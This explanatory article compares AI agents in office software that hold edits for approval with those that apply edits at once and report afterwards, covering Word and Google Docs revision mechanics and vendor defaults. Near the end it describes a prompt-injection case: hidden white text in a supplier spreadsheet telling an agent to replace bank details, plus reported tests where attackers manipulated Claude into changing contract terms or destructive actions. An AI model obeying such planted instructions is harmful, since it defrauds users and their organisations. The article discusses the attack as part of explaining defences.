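# AI edits in office software: held for approval, or applied at once and reported afterwards

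## What is the difference between an edit that waits and an edit already made?

AI agents in office software edit documents, spreadsheets and presentations when a user asks them to. Here, an agent is a program that uses a language model to work out the steps of a task and then carries them out with the application's own tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot returns text for the user to paste in. The application can handle an agent's edit in one of two ways. In propose-and-accept, the edit has no final effect until a person approves it. In apply-then-report, the edit takes effect at once and the user learns afterwards what changed.

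A pending suggestion is an edit that the agent has written but nobody has yet accepted or rejected. A direct edit goes into the file as soon as the agent makes it, replacing whatever was there. A tracked change is an insertion, deletion or format change that the application marks visibly until someone accepts or rejects it. Word underlines additions, strikes through deletions and gives each author a colour, according to Microsoft's *Track changes in Word*. A change report is an agent's account of edits it has already made, ranging from a one-line summary to an itemised list.

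Three features much older than AI agents affect how easily a user can get back to the earlier text. Autosave stores the file at short intervals without a command from the user. Undo reverses the most recent actions, latest first, and usually reaches back only as far as the current session. Version history keeps earlier saved states of the file, and version restore returns the file to one of them. When saving took a deliberate command, a user who disliked a batch of changes could close the file without saving and keep the earlier text. With autosave on, a direct edit is usually in the stored file before the user has read it.

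### One request under each design

Suppose a manager opens her organisation's 12-page policy on remote working, a file she shares with several colleagues, and tells the agent, "Shorten this policy and update the dates." The agent composes 18 edits that cut or condense passages and 12 that change dates. Most are fine, but one cut removes a sentence that exempts staff hired before 2020, and one new date replaces the date of an old agreement, which should have stayed the same.

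Under propose-and-accept, the agent attaches each edit to the passage it would change and leaves the old wording in place. The manager sees 30 pending suggestions. She opens one and compares the old wording with the new. If she accepts the suggestion, the new wording replaces the old, and if she rejects it, the application discards it. She has dealt with 12 suggestions and is halfway down page five when a meeting starts and she closes her laptop. The policy is now partly revised, and if she never returns to the other 18, the later pages will keep their out-of-date dates. If she had reached the exemption, she would have seen the sentence marked for deletion, but nothing would have made her stop and think about it.

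Under apply-then-report, the agent makes the same edits but writes each one into the document as it goes. Autosave stores the result, and colleagues who have the policy open see the text change. A minute or two later, a change report appears beside the document, showing that the policy has gone from 12 pages to nine and the dates are current. The manager reads the report, skims the first page and leaves for her meeting with the job apparently done. But the agent has also deleted the exemption, and the report may well not mention it, since "condensed section 4" accurately describes the edit that removed it. If a colleague notices the gap three weeks later, someone will have to find the old sentence in the version history and put it back by hand, or restore the whole earlier version and lose what people have written since.

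The manager's inattention costs something under either design. Under propose-and-accept it leaves good edits unused, and under apply-then-report it leaves bad edits in force.

### Four things that the contrast bundles together

In their plainest forms the two designs differ in four respects at once.

| | Propose-and-accept | Apply-then-report |
|---|---|---|
| When the edit takes effect | When a person accepts it | As soon as the agent makes it |
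| Who can see it meanwhile | Often only the person who asked | Everyone with access to the file |
| How many edits one decision covers | Usually one | Usually the whole request |
| What happens if the user does nothing | The old text stands | The new text stands |

Designers can set each of these separately, and people can easily credit or blame "approval" for something caused by the setting in another row.

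An edit takes effect when it becomes the wording that people quote, export and act on. That moment is easier to pinpoint in a spreadsheet than in a policy, because other cells may recalculate as soon as a figure changes. An edit can also wait without needing anyone's approval. For example, an application could show the edits, wait ten minutes and then apply them unless the manager objects.

Visibility can also vary on its own. A pending suggestion may sit in a private panel, where only the manager reads it, or in the shared file, where all her colleagues do. Sometimes visibility is the only reason to wait, because even a good edit can reveal something to the wrong people. Word's agent normally edits the document directly, but it asks for confirmation first when it draws on a user's work data in a shared document. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* says this is to prevent accidental sharing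 of sensitive or unintended content with collaborators.

How much checking goes on probably depends most on how many edits each decision covers. Partial acceptance, in which the manager accepts some of the 30 edits and rejects others, takes up to 30 decisions. If she presses a button that accepts everything, she makes one decision and may know little more about the individual edits than someone who reads a change report. In a staged batch, the agent makes all of a task's changes in a separate copy or layer, which the user commits or discards at the end. In plan approval, the user approves a description of the intended edits before the agent makes any. The manager might agree to "condense sections 3 to 7 and bring all dates up to 2026" and be unable to catch the lost exemption, because the plan would not have mentioned it.

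The remaining difference is the default, which is what happens when the user does nothing. People abandon reviews, go on holiday and forget, so a fair share of edits will in practice be settled by default. Neither default is safe in general, because an old date left in a policy can mislead staff as badly as a wrong new one.

### Tracked changes are a mixed case

Tracked changes fit neither column of the table. When the agent enters its edits in the shared policy as tracked changes, colleagues can already read the new wording in the file. Someone still has to accept or reject it, and the file keeps the old wording until then.

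Whether a pending edit looks final depends on the reader's display settings. Word's "No Markup" view hides the marks and shows the document with the changes included, while its "Original" view shows the document without them. Neither view accepts or rejects the changes. Two colleagues could therefore open the same file and see the policy with the exemption in one case and without it in the other, and each might take that version for the current rule. Hiding the marks before printing does not remove them. Turning off Track Changes stops Word from marking new changes, but the old marks remain until someone accepts or rejects them.

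Tracked changes also let a reviewer accept one edit or many at once. Microsoft describes commands to accept a single change and move to the next, accept all changes shown, or accept every change in the document. The resulting clean file can be the same whether the reviewer was careful or hasty.

A tracked change works like a pending suggestion for the person who has to decide on it, but more like a direct edit for a colleague who opens the file with the marks hidden. So when an organisation says its agent "only suggests", that may not be true for colleagues who read the file this way.

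### The older vocabulary of automation

Engineers faced the same choice long before office agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a human operator and a computer might divide control of remote underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Their work is usually cited as the source of the "levels of automation", a ten-step scale from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone.

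Three of the middle levels describe the designs discussed here, and *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) restates them in a slightly shortened scale. At level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation "when and if the human approves", which is propose-and-accept. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead, as in the example of the ten-minute delay. At level 7 the computer chooses a method, executes it and "necessarily informs the human", which is apply-then-report. The word "necessarily" distinguishes this from level 8, where the computer informs the human only on request. An agent that rewrites the policy without telling the manager, so that she has to check the version history to find out, is at level 8.

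The scale provides useful names, but it fits a long editing task less well than it seems to. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reports that the short list most later writers reproduce leaves out much of the three-page table in the 1978 report. The table's original title limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Shortening a policy can count as one step or about 30. If the manager approves a plan and the agent then makes 30 edits without asking again, the agent is at level 5 for the plan and level 7 for each edit. Calling the whole task "level 5" would hide the fact that nobody checked the individual edits.

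Johnson and colleagues note that the original table also listed approving an action and telling the human about it as separate functions. A design can therefore include both. An agent could wait for approval and then report what it actually did, which would help when the finished edits differ from the approved plan. A manager who sees the wrong paragraph disappear would also want to stop the computer partway. The table had no function for this, although one of its levels depends on the human being able to do it.

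In another objection, they ask whether a computer that only supplies the options really has less power than one that chooses among them, if the human has no other way of knowing what the options are. The manager reviewing her 30 suggestions is in that position. She can reject a bad one, but if the agent missed a thirteenth date that needed changing in the policy, no suggestion will bring it to her attention. Approval therefore does very little about edits an agent should have proposed but didn't.

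Other critics object to having a single scale. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates the amount of automation from the amount of human control and aims for high levels of both. Propose-and-accept can come close to that combination, since the agent does all the drafting and the manager still decides every edit. But real control depends on her reading what she accepts.

Researchers have applied the scale to ordinary software as well as vehicles. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to programs that let people explore data through interactive displays, and found only five of the ten levels represented. In one system, the agent proposes to merge or split groups of documents and gives the user some time to accept or decline. At the highest level found, the system acts autonomously and then informs the human.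 The review also found that the literature had explored these higher levels less, so there is not much research of this kind on agents that act first.

Aviation's terms for this distinction are management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation works towards goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's agreement before it begins a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, for example, entered service with a flight management system that would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot steps in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied proposals to put air traffic controllers in a similar position, with aircraft choosing more of their own paths and the controller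 handling the exceptions. A weakness of management by consent is that people may come to give their consent out of habit. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well 30 Boeing 757 pilots could make informed decisions about what the automation proposed.

Propose-and-accept is management by consent applied to text. Apply-then-report resembles management by exception, with the large difference that a document can be returned to its earlier wording, sometimes with a single keystroke. A pilot or controller has to object in time, because climbing again doesn't undo the time an aircraft has spent too low. The best argument for letting an agent edit first is that its edits can be reversed, but this holds only if someone notices that the wording needs to go back before anyone has acted on the text or built on it.

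So the choice for the manager's policy depends partly on the review burden, the time and attention she spends inspecting and deciding on the agent's edits. It also depends on her catch rate, the share of bad edits that a reviewer rejects or corrects. Rubber-stamping, which means approving edits without judging them, would bring the catch rate close to zero however many approvals the software requires. If the edits are applied at once, more depends on late detection (whether anyone notices the missing exemption, and how soon) and then on recovery (how much undo and version restore can still repair by then). Scale affects all of this. The manager can reasonably read thirty edits to one policy, but the same instruction applied to 200 policies would produce about 6,000 edits, and it is hard to imagine her reading every one, before or after they take effect.

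## How does software hold an edit as pending, or apply it at once?

To hold the manager's 30 suggestions as pending, the application must keep both the old and the new wording and record which is which. Word and Google Docs both put the new wording into the document immediately, with a label attached. When the user accepts or rejects an edit, the application mostly removes the label and whichever text the user decided against.

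### Revision marks in a Word file

A Word file in the current .docx format consists largely of XML, a text format in which paired tags enclose a piece of content and describe it. When someone adds a phrase with Track Changes on, Word encloses it in an insertion tag. When someone deletes a phrase, Word leaves it in the file and encloses it in a deletion tag. The agent's mistaken change to the date of the old agreement might look like this, without some of the inner tags:

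```
the agreement of
<w:del w:id="7" w:author="Agent" w:date="2026-12-01T09:14:00Z">2019</w:del>
<w:ins w:id="8" w:author="Agent" w:date="2026-12-01T09:14:00Z">2026</w:ins>
```

Each revision mark has its own identifier and usually an author and a date. Only the identifier is required, according to the copy of the file-format standard that docx4java hosts, so a program can write a valid mark that doesn't show who made the change.

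*Accepting Revisions in Open XML Word-Processing Documents* (White, 2009) explains how a program accepts such marks. For an insertion, the program deletes the tags and keeps the text between them. For a deletion, it deletes both the tags and the text. Rejection is the reverse. Once the tags are gone, nothing in the current text distinguishes an accepted edit from the original wording.

Some marks take more work to accept. For example, accepting the deletion of a paragraph break joins the two paragraphs and gives the result the second one's formatting. White counted more than 40 elements that a program must process. The standard defines the marks but not the procedure for accepting them, so two programs could in principle produce different results from the same file.

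White's first example of using this procedure is a document library that automatically accepts every revision when someone saves a file there, so that no marks reach people outside the company. In such a library, the 18 suggestions the manager never got to would become final without anyone deciding on them. The format can record that an edit is pending, but it can't ensure that a person, rather than software, accepts it.

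AI agents can also record their edits as tracked changes. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word* describes a mode that shows the old text as a deletion and the new text as an insertion. The user then reviews the changes in Word's own review pane, as they would a colleague's edits.

### Suggestions in Google Docs

Google Docs stores a suggested phrase in the document like any other text, but labels it with the identifier of the suggestion it belongs to. According to Google's developer guide *Work with comments and suggestions*, a program can request the document with the suggestions in place, with all of them accepted, or with all of them left out. The choice affects the position of the text after a suggestion. In the guide's example, a paragraph after a pending insertion of 19 characters starts at position 51 with the suggestion in place and at position 32 without it. A program that took a position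 from one version and used it to edit the other would put its edit in the wrong place.

*Systems and methods for managing suggested edits*, a Google patent (Pereira Filho, Saviano and colleagues, 2019), describes what happens to each kind of edit. The product may differ from the patent in its details, but the developer guide shows that it handles insertions and formatting as the patent describes.

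| Type of edit | While the edit waits | On acceptance, the application | On rejection, the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | The new text is in the document, with a mark | removes the mark | deletes the new text |
| Deletion | The old text stays, with a mark | deletes the old text | removes the mark |
| Formatting | The proposed format sits beside the current one | replaces the current format | discards the proposed format |
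| Move | The text stays where it is, with a note of its new position | moves the text | removes the note |
| Replacement | Old and new text are both present, with marks linking them | deletes the old text | deletes the new text |

Several changes can share one identifier, in which case the user has to accept or reject them together. If someone types "h" and then "i", the software merges the two insertions into one suggestion. Depending on rules like this, the agent's rewrite of a paragraph in the policy could reach the manager as one suggestion or as a dozen, and she can only accept or reject each suggestion as a whole.

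According to Google's release notes, outside programs have been able to write, accept and reject suggestions since September 30, 2026 through the Google Docs API, the set of commands other software uses to operate Docs. To have its edits held as suggestions rather than applied at once, a program sends the same editing commands as usual and sets one field, the write mode, to "SUGGEST". According to its changelog, StackOne's *Google Docs connector*, a product that links other software to Docs, had a bug that dropped this field, so programs that asked for suggestions made direct edits instead. The bug was fixed on November 12, 2026.

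The API also doesn't support every edit as a suggestion. If a program in suggestion mode tries to delete a header or add a tab (a separate page within the document), Docs returns an error. An agent that is only allowed to suggest must leave such changes out or hand them to the user. Google also warns that Docs may save a change to the text but fail to save the suggestion or comment that goes with it, so developers have to check for this.

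### Three places where a pending edit can live

Software can hold a pending edit as marks in the shared file. Who sees the marks depends on permissions. When Google (2014) introduced suggestions, people with commenting rights could make them, people with editing rights could accept or reject them, and people who could only view the document didn't see a suggested edit until someone accepted it.

A private preview keeps the edit out of the shared document until the user approves it. Google (2026) announced that edits suggested in Docs by Gemini, its AI assistant, stay private until the person who asked for them approves them. An edit can also wait in the agent's own application before it is sent to Docs. Google's server for connecting AI agents to Docs, generally available since November 24, 2026, can ask the user to approve an action through a form. Both methods prevent colleagues from reading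 a bad edit while it waits, but also from pointing out what is wrong with it.

The third place software can hold a pending edit is a separate copy. A chatbot that returns a full revised draft leaves the original alone, but the user has to work out what changed. For *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) asked 64 professionals how they handled such drafts. Most said they worked the chatbot's changes into their own draft by hand, but 17% said they copied the new version whole. A separate copy suits a staged batch because it can hold a change that touches hundreds of cells or several files. However, it goes out of date as soon as somebody edits the original.

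### What a direct edit leaves behind

When an application applies an edit directly, what happens to the old wording depends on how the application stores documents. With Track Changes off, Word replaces the text and keeps no trace of the old sentence in the current document, so the user has to rely on undo or an earlier saved version to recover it.

Google Docs instead saves a document as a log of changes, each of which inserts text, deletes text or applies a style (Google, 2010). Each edit adds an entry to the end of the log, and Docs displays the document by replaying the log from the beginning. A direct deletion therefore removes the exemption from the page everyone reads, but the entry that inserted it remains in the log. In principle, software can rebuild the policy from before the agent's edits by stopping the replay earlier.

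An application that has both the earlier and the later text can compute the differences between them. The usual method aligns the two versions word by word, then marks words found only in the old version as deletions and words found only in the new one as insertions. InkSync, the editor that Laban and colleagues built, uses this method for pending suggestions. The language model supplies a passage of original text and its replacement. The editor aligns them with the Levenshtein algorithm, which finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, and colours the result. The user sees this comparison before accepting the edit, but the editor could run the same calculation after applying it.

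Comparing two versions of a file can show changes that live tracking misses. White notes that Word 2007 warned users that it did not track the merging, insertion or deletion of table cells. But when a user saved the table before and after such changes and ran Word's Compare command on the two files, Word marked the changes as revisions.

Comparison loses some information. If a colleague was typing in the policy while the agent worked, her changes will appear among the agent's unless the application also recorded who made each change. A comparison also can't show which edits belong together or why the agent made them. The application's own record may be incomplete too. Excel's Show Changes pane, a running list of recent edits, covers values and formulas but leaves out formatting, charts and PivotTables (interactive summary tables). Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* adds that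 the previous value may be missing when code or an add-in made the edit, which is how many outside agents would edit a workbook.

An application that applies edits at once could still show the manager all 30 changed passages with the old wording struck through, including the lost exemption. If she gets only a line about a shorter policy and current dates, someone designed the report that way. The designs differ more in when the edit takes effect and which text stands if she does nothing than in the information they could give her.

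### Accepting two edits out of three

Accepting only some of the edits works well when they are independent, as most of the date changes in the policy are, but can cause serious problems when they depend on each other.

Suppose the manager also keeps a budget workbook. Column B lists this year's costs: 300,000 for salaries, 120,000 for rent and 80,000 for software, a total of 500,000. Cell B6 holds a growth rate of 8%, and increasing the total by that rate gives 540,000 for next year. The 8% was a rough allowance of about 5% for price rises and 3% for new work.

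The contracts for next year have now arrived, and she asks the agent to build them in. It proposes three edits:

- It fills the empty column C with next year's contract prices: 312,000, 126,000 and 87,000, which add up to 525,000.
- It repoints the total so that the formula sums column C instead of column B.
- It lowers the growth rate from 8% to 3%, because column C now includes the price rises.

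The manager checks the new column against the contracts and accepts it. She also accepts the new formula, since the total should use the new prices. She rejects the edit to the growth rate because her director approved 8% and nobody has told her that it changed. The workbook now adds 8% to 525,000 and gives a total of 567,000 instead of the correct 540,750. Both edits she accepted were correct, but without the third, the workbook counts the price rises twice and the budget is 26,250 too high.

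| Edits accepted | Calculation | Next year's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 × 1.08 | 540,000 |
| Column, formula and rate | 525,000 × 1.03 | 540,750 |
| Column and formula | 525,000 × 1.08 | 567,000 |
| Column and rate | 500,000 × 1.03 | 515,000 |
| Formula and rate | 0 × 1.03 | 0 |

Accepting any two of the three edits gives a wrong total. In one case the formula adds up an empty column and gives zero, which she would notice. The other two totals look like ordinary budget figures.

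By tracing the formula, the software could have warned the manager that the new total needs column C. The link between column C and the growth rate is harder to detect, because it depends on what the 8% was meant to cover, which no formula in the workbook records. The agent took that link into account when it lowered the rate, so it is best placed to mark the three edits as a group that must be accepted or rejected together. Google Docs can already store such a group using a shared identifier. However, grouping the edits prevents the manager from rejecting the rate change alone, even if she has a good reason to.

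### Why spreadsheets are harder than prose

A reader can understand an old sentence and a new one shown side by side, but a formula needs a single number from each cell it refers to. While the change to the growth rate is pending, the total has to use either the old 8% or the new 3%. If it uses 8%, the manager can't see what the edit would do. If it uses 3%, the edit has in effect already happened, and every formula that depends on the total has changed too.

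The application could calculate the workbook twice and show both results, but this amounts to keeping a separate copy and only covers the case where she accepts every edit. Three edits that she can accept or reject separately allow eight combinations, and ten allow 1,024. The policy's 30 edits allow more than a billion, but that hardly matters because deleting a sentence on page two doesn't change the wording on page nine.

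Recalculation also means that a list of edits can understate their effects. In an example from MrExcel's *Excel 2024* (2024), someone types a new value in cell B5 and formulas in many other cells recalculate, but Excel logs only the change to B5. For the budget, a useful report would have to compare results as well as entries, so that the manager saw the total move from 540,000 to 567,000, which is also the best clue she could get that something had gone wrong.

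When a user has switched off automatic calculation, Excel marks a formula's value as out of date by striking it through if the underlying data has changed since the last calculation, according to Microsoft's *Stale Value Formatting*. The new input is already in its cell by then, so only the recalculation is pending and there is no edit to approve.

Excel once offered something closer to Word's review. Its old Track Changes feature let users accept or reject each change in a shared workbook. It highlighted values already in the cells, so rejecting a change meant reversing an edit that had taken effect. Microsoft has since replaced shared workbooks with co-authoring, in which several people edit a cloud file at once, and notes that co-authoring "doesn't provide the ability to track changes". Users can still find the old commands, but Microsoft tells them in *About the shared workbook feature*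 not to put such a workbook on OneDrive or SharePoint, its cloud storage services. So an agent in a co-authored workbook has nothing like Word's revision marks, and a developer who wants its edits held for approval has to build a preview or use a copy of the workbook.

### When a colleague edits the text under a suggestion

The manager's colleagues can keep editing the policy while her suggestions wait, so a suggestion may be out of date by the time she reads it. Part of the problem is that other edits can move the text it applies to. In Google's 2010 explanation, John and Luiz are editing the line "EASY AS 123". John deletes characters 9 to 11, the three digits. Luiz has meanwhile typed "IT" at the start, so in his version those positions hold an S, a space and the 1. Docs corrects for this by moving John's deletion two places to the right. This technique, operational transformation, guarantees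 that everyone has the same text once all the changes have arrived, but it doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense.

An agent that reads a document, works for a minute and then writes to it faces the same problem. Google's *Class WriteControl* describes two ways to handle it. A program can specify a required revision, and Docs will reject the request if anyone has edited the document since. Alternatively, it can specify a target revision, and Docs will merge the program's changes with any edits collaborators have made since. Rejection is safer, but the agent might have to start again several times in a busy document. Merging applies the edit even though the agent wrote it without reading the latest text.

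In InkSync, each displayed suggestion applies to an exact string of the original text. If the author's own edits remove that string, the system records the suggestion as "implicitly dismissed". This avoids overwriting the author's work, but correcting one comma in a paragraph could discard a good rewrite of it. If the string occurs more than once, InkSync by default offers the edit only at the first occurrence, which could easily be the wrong place for a short string such as "2024".

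Docs is more permissive. In the method that Pereira Filho and colleagues describe, users can still edit text marked for deletion until someone accepts or rejects the suggestion. Suppose a colleague adds a few words to the exemption after it is marked, and the manager then accepts the deletion. The new words are deleted too if the software treats them as part of the marked passage; otherwise they remain in the document without the rest of their sentence.

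Another patent, Google's *Systems and methods for resolving privileged edits within suggested edits*, covers edits made inside a suggested insertion, which the software handles according to the permissions of the people involved. If a user with only commenting rights suggests a sentence and an editor corrects a date in it, the correction becomes part of the suggestion, and the two are accepted or rejected together. If another commenter makes the correction, it remains a suggestion that someone has to accept separately.

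These rules all check only the text that the suggestion would change, but a suggestion can go out of date without anyone touching that text. For example, the agent might propose cutting a sentence about equipment costs from section 4 of the policy because section 2 already covers the point. The next day, a colleague decides that section 2 is the repetition and deletes the sentence there. The passage in section 4 still matches the agent's suggestion, so the software reports no conflict. When the manager accepts the suggestion, the policy no longer mentions equipment costs.

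## Which design do office products use, and why?

Word and Google Docs can both hold an agent's edits for approval, but their makers have chosen opposite defaults. On April 22, 2026, Microsoft announced that direct editing was now the default for Copilot, its AI assistant, in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The same day, Google (2026) announced private suggestions from Gemini in Docs, which wait for approval from the person who requested them.

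The table shows what seven products do with an edit if the user doesn't change any settings or ask for anything different.

| Product | When an edit takes effect by default | Exceptions and alternatives | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Word | At once | Preview first in some shared documents; Track Changes; chat only | Default since April 2026 |
| Copilot in Excel | At once | Plan first; chat only | Default since April 2026 |
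| Gemini in Google Docs | When the person who asked approves it | File actions such as sharing also need confirmation | April 2026 |
| Claude for Word | At once | Tracked changes mode; confirmation of risky operations | Released April 2026 |
| Claude for Excel | At once | Warning before overwriting data; confirmation of risky operations | Undated help page |
| ChatGPT for Excel | After the user gives permission | User can ask for a plan first | Beta March 2026, general release May 2026 |
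| Notion's agent | At once | Suggested edits; plan first | Suggested edits since August 2026 |

Five of the seven products apply edits at once. Most of those five can also hold edits for approval, but the user usually has to choose this before the agent starts.

### Track Changes in Word

Copilot in Word opens with editing switched on, according to Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word*. The alternative, "Chat only", keeps its answers out of the document. After an edit, Copilot recaps what it did and the user can review the changes through controls in the document, according to a Microsoft roadmap entry copied on cloudscout.one, a site that follows Microsoft's product plans. Copilot therefore applies edits at once and reports them afterwards, with a prompt to review them. If Track Changes is on, its edits go into the document as tracked changes.

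Microsoft's pages conflict on whether Copilot can turn on Track Changes. Microsoft's guide to editing with Copilot lists this as something Copilot can't do. But Hendrich (2026) announced in *Copilot in Word* on April 8 that users could now turn on Track Changes from Copilot, at first only in a preview version for Windows. On June 8, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the general release on Windows and Mac would begin that month and finish by early July.

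The guide is probably out of date. It also lists adding comments among the things Copilot can't do, which both announcements contradict, and describes the whole editing feature as still rolling out. So by late 2026, Word users on Windows or Mac can most likely ask for tracked changes in the same request as the edit. Hendrich promised the same for Word on the web, but the June notice covers only the desktop versions.

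Even so, the user has to ask for tracking. The first example prompt in both announcements begins by telling Copilot to turn on Track Changes, although Microsoft describes Copilot's changes as "visible by default", which could suggest that tracking is automatic. If the manager types only "Shorten this policy and update the dates" while tracking is off, the exemption disappears without a revision mark. Adding "and turn on Track Changes" would get all 30 edits marked, but she has to think of this before she has any reason to suspect a problem.

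Claude for Word works similarly. The user has to switch to its tracked changes mode, and Anthropic advises people to review every edit before accepting it. The Decoder's *Microsoft Copilot in Word can now track changes and manage comments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude for Word only a few days earlier.

### When Copilot in Word has to ask first

The exception for shared documents applies when Copilot uses Work IQ, the Microsoft system that lets it draw on a user's files, emails and meetings. Copilot then shows its changes in the chat and waits for the user to confirm them before applying them.

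Suppose the manager asks Copilot to update the policy to reflect recent decisions, and it finds an email about an office closure that her director hasn't announced and writes a sentence about it. A direct edit would show that sentence to everyone who had the policy open. She could undo the edit within seconds, but any colleague who had already read it would still know about the closure. With the preview, only she sees the sentence unless she approves the edit.

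Here Microsoft holds the edit for approval because undoing it afterwards would be too late. The preview might also help the manager notice the missing exemption, but Microsoft didn't introduce it to catch mistakes like that. If she hadn't shared the policy with anyone, Copilot could rewrite every section without showing her a preview, because neither the size of an edit nor the importance of the text triggers one.

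It is less clear how often the exception applies. *Welcome to Copilot in Word* describes the preview as happening in shared documents generally, and doesn't mention work data. If that is right, Copilot in Word holds its edits for approval whenever a document is shared, and applies them directly only in private documents.

Microsoft's more detailed guide supports the narrower rule. It tells users to be careful with shared files because Copilot changes the document directly, a warning that would make little sense if every shared document had a preview. However, the same guide states that Copilot uses Work IQ to create and refine content in Word, so the two rules may have much the same effect for people whose licence includes Work IQ. An organisation that wants to rely on the preview should test it on one of its own shared documents, with the licences its staff have.

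Microsoft doesn't describe a similar preview for Excel, although the same accident could happen there. According to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*, Copilot can search a user's work files for context, and anyone with access to a workbook can see Copilot's changes once the user saves them. Copilot could therefore copy a confidential salary figure into a shared budget.

### Spreadsheet agents use other safeguards

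Word keeps new text beside the old so the user can accept or reject it. None of the three Excel agents does this with cell values, and each has a different substitute.

Copilot in Excel opens in edit mode and changes the workbook as the user watches, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*. The user can interrupt it with a Stop button. In April 2026, Microsoft announced a switch above the prompt box between "Allow editing" and "Chat only". A plan mode lets the user confirm the approach before Copilot starts, but no setting lets the user approve each change individually.

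Claude for Excel also changes cells directly, but it warns the user before overwriting existing data, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*. In the manager's budget, it could fill the empty column C with next year's prices without a warning. Changing the formula for the total and lowering the growth rate from 8% to 3% should each trigger a warning, because those cells already have contents. The warnings would usefully draw her attention to edits that replace something, but they wouldn't show her that the new growth rate belongs with the new prices, and she might well refuse it for the same reason as before.

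ChatGPT for Excel comes closest to propose-and-accept. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026) says that ChatGPT asks for permission before it changes a workbook, so that users can "review each step and undo edits if needed". But users who give permission may not be approving particular values, and the mention of undo suggests that they review some edits afterwards.

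OpenAI's more recent help page, *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, doesn't repeat this promise. It advises users to ask for a plan before big edits and to review the changed cells before relying on them. It also describes a newer arrangement in which Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, operates an open workbook through the same add-in. The page tells users to review Codex's changes before saving or sharing, so in this arrangement the edits are applied first and reported afterwards. OpenAI may well have kept the permission step in the add-in itself, but users should check that it appears before they depend on it.

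All three companies have also advised users to work on a copy. OpenAI recommends duplicating the file for important work, and Anthropic recommends starting from a trusted copy before asking Claude for extensive edits. In an earlier set of answers about Excel, Microsoft recommended a copy for any critical or sensitive workbook. In effect, the user has to create a staged batch by hand and remember to do so before the agent starts.

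### Products have moved in both directions

Copilot in Excel has changed its approach twice. In the summer of 2024, it stopped changing table data directly and began describing the planned changes and offering an "Apply" button, according to a roadmap entry reproduced in cloudscout.one's *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)* (2024). This was closer to plan approval than to pending suggestions, because the user saw a description and could refine it before Copilot changed the table. Less than two years later, Microsoft made direct editing the default. In November 2026, it also brought full Word, Excel and PowerPoint editing into the separate Copilot app, which syncs changes back to the regular Office applications (Microsoft, 2026).

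Notion, which makes software for shared notes, documents and databases, has moved the other way by adding an option to approve edits first. Its agent originally made all its changes directly. Since August 28, 2026, users can ask it to "suggest edits" and then work down the page approving each one (Notion, *Ask your agent to suggest edits*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) scheduled a similar "Suggest edits" option for late August to mid-September in Copilot Pages, its web-based documents for working on material with Copilot. A few months earlier, it had made direct editing the default in Word.

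These products increasingly offer both designs and differ mainly in which is the default. The kind of edit seems to partly explain which design they use. Notion recommends suggestions for "line-level changes, like a pass for grammar". Microsoft's examples of work that Copilot should simply do are formatting, restructuring, building visuals and transforming data. Accepting only some of the changes works much better for grammar corrections than for the connected parts of a restructured report or a reshaped table. Neither company gives this reason, but their examples are consistent with it.

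Gemini doesn't fit this pattern, because it holds its edits for approval even when the user asks for changes across a whole document. Google avoids the problem of dependent edits by offering two buttons, "Accept all" and "Reject all". If these were the manager's only options, she would have to reject 28 good edits to the policy to keep out two bad ones, or accept everything and fix the exemption and the old date by hand. The second choice is faster, and she would do much the same work as someone whose agent had edited directly. She could make those fixes before her colleagues saw the new text only if she copied it elsewhere first, since accepting the edits also makes them visible.

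### The reasons vendors give

Microsoft mainly argues that Copilot is most valuable when it "performs the work" rather than "just suggesting steps". It says earlier language models weren't powerful enough to operate the applications, so Copilot could answer questions but did poorly when users asked it to change a document. Newer models follow instructions better and handle multi-step edits more reliably.

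Microsoft's comparison is a good argument for an agent over a chatbot, but a much weaker one for applying edits at once over holding them for approval. A chatbot that explains how to build a PivotTable leaves the user to build it. If an agent writes 30 edits to a policy and holds them for approval, the manager only has to decide whether to accept them. The comparison leaves out this option, even though Word has had the tools for it for decades.

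Microsoft has cited user control to defend both approval beforehand and review afterwards. In its 2024 roadmap entry, it justified the "Apply" button in Excel by saying that it gave users more awareness and control. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described direct edits in Word as "fully reviewable and reversible" and added that users could turn direct editing off. The company calls control "non-negotiable" and explains that people need to review changes and keep the ones they want.

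Microsoft seems to accept that review afterwards needs more support. In April it promised to make changes easier to preview and understand, and in November Microsoft (2026) added links from Copilot's reply in Excel to the places it had changed. Hendrich recommends that legal, finance and compliance staff use Track Changes when they need an audit trail (a record of who changed what). Reserving Track Changes for such work is sensible if people recognise in advance which work is high-stakes. The manager might not see a routine update to a remote working policy as high-stakes, although the exemption matters a great deal to the staff it covers.

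Anthropic has Claude ask the user to confirm risky operations, for a reason that has more to do with security than with the quality of the model's writing. A document from outside the organisation can contain hidden instructions that an agent mistakes for the user's, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a supplier's spreadsheet might contain white text on a white background telling the agent to replace the bank details on the payments sheet. Anthropic reports that its tests found situations in which attackers could manipulate Claude into changing contract terms or financial figures, or into destructive actions if it was working unsupervised. Confirmation helps because the user never asked for the edit and may notice that it has nothing to do with her request. Anthropic doesn't define which operations count as risky.

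In Anthropic's *Q&A*, Notion's Eric Liu argues that suggested edits and version history remain critical because organisations using agents at scale face the problem that software for human collaboration has already solved. Notion is stricter about changes outside its own pages. It says that under a feature introduced in beta in September 2026, its agent changes nothing in a connected tool, such as the code-hosting site GitHub, until the user approves. The company doesn't explain the difference, but it can offer version history for its own pages and can't be sure of reversing a change in another company's software.

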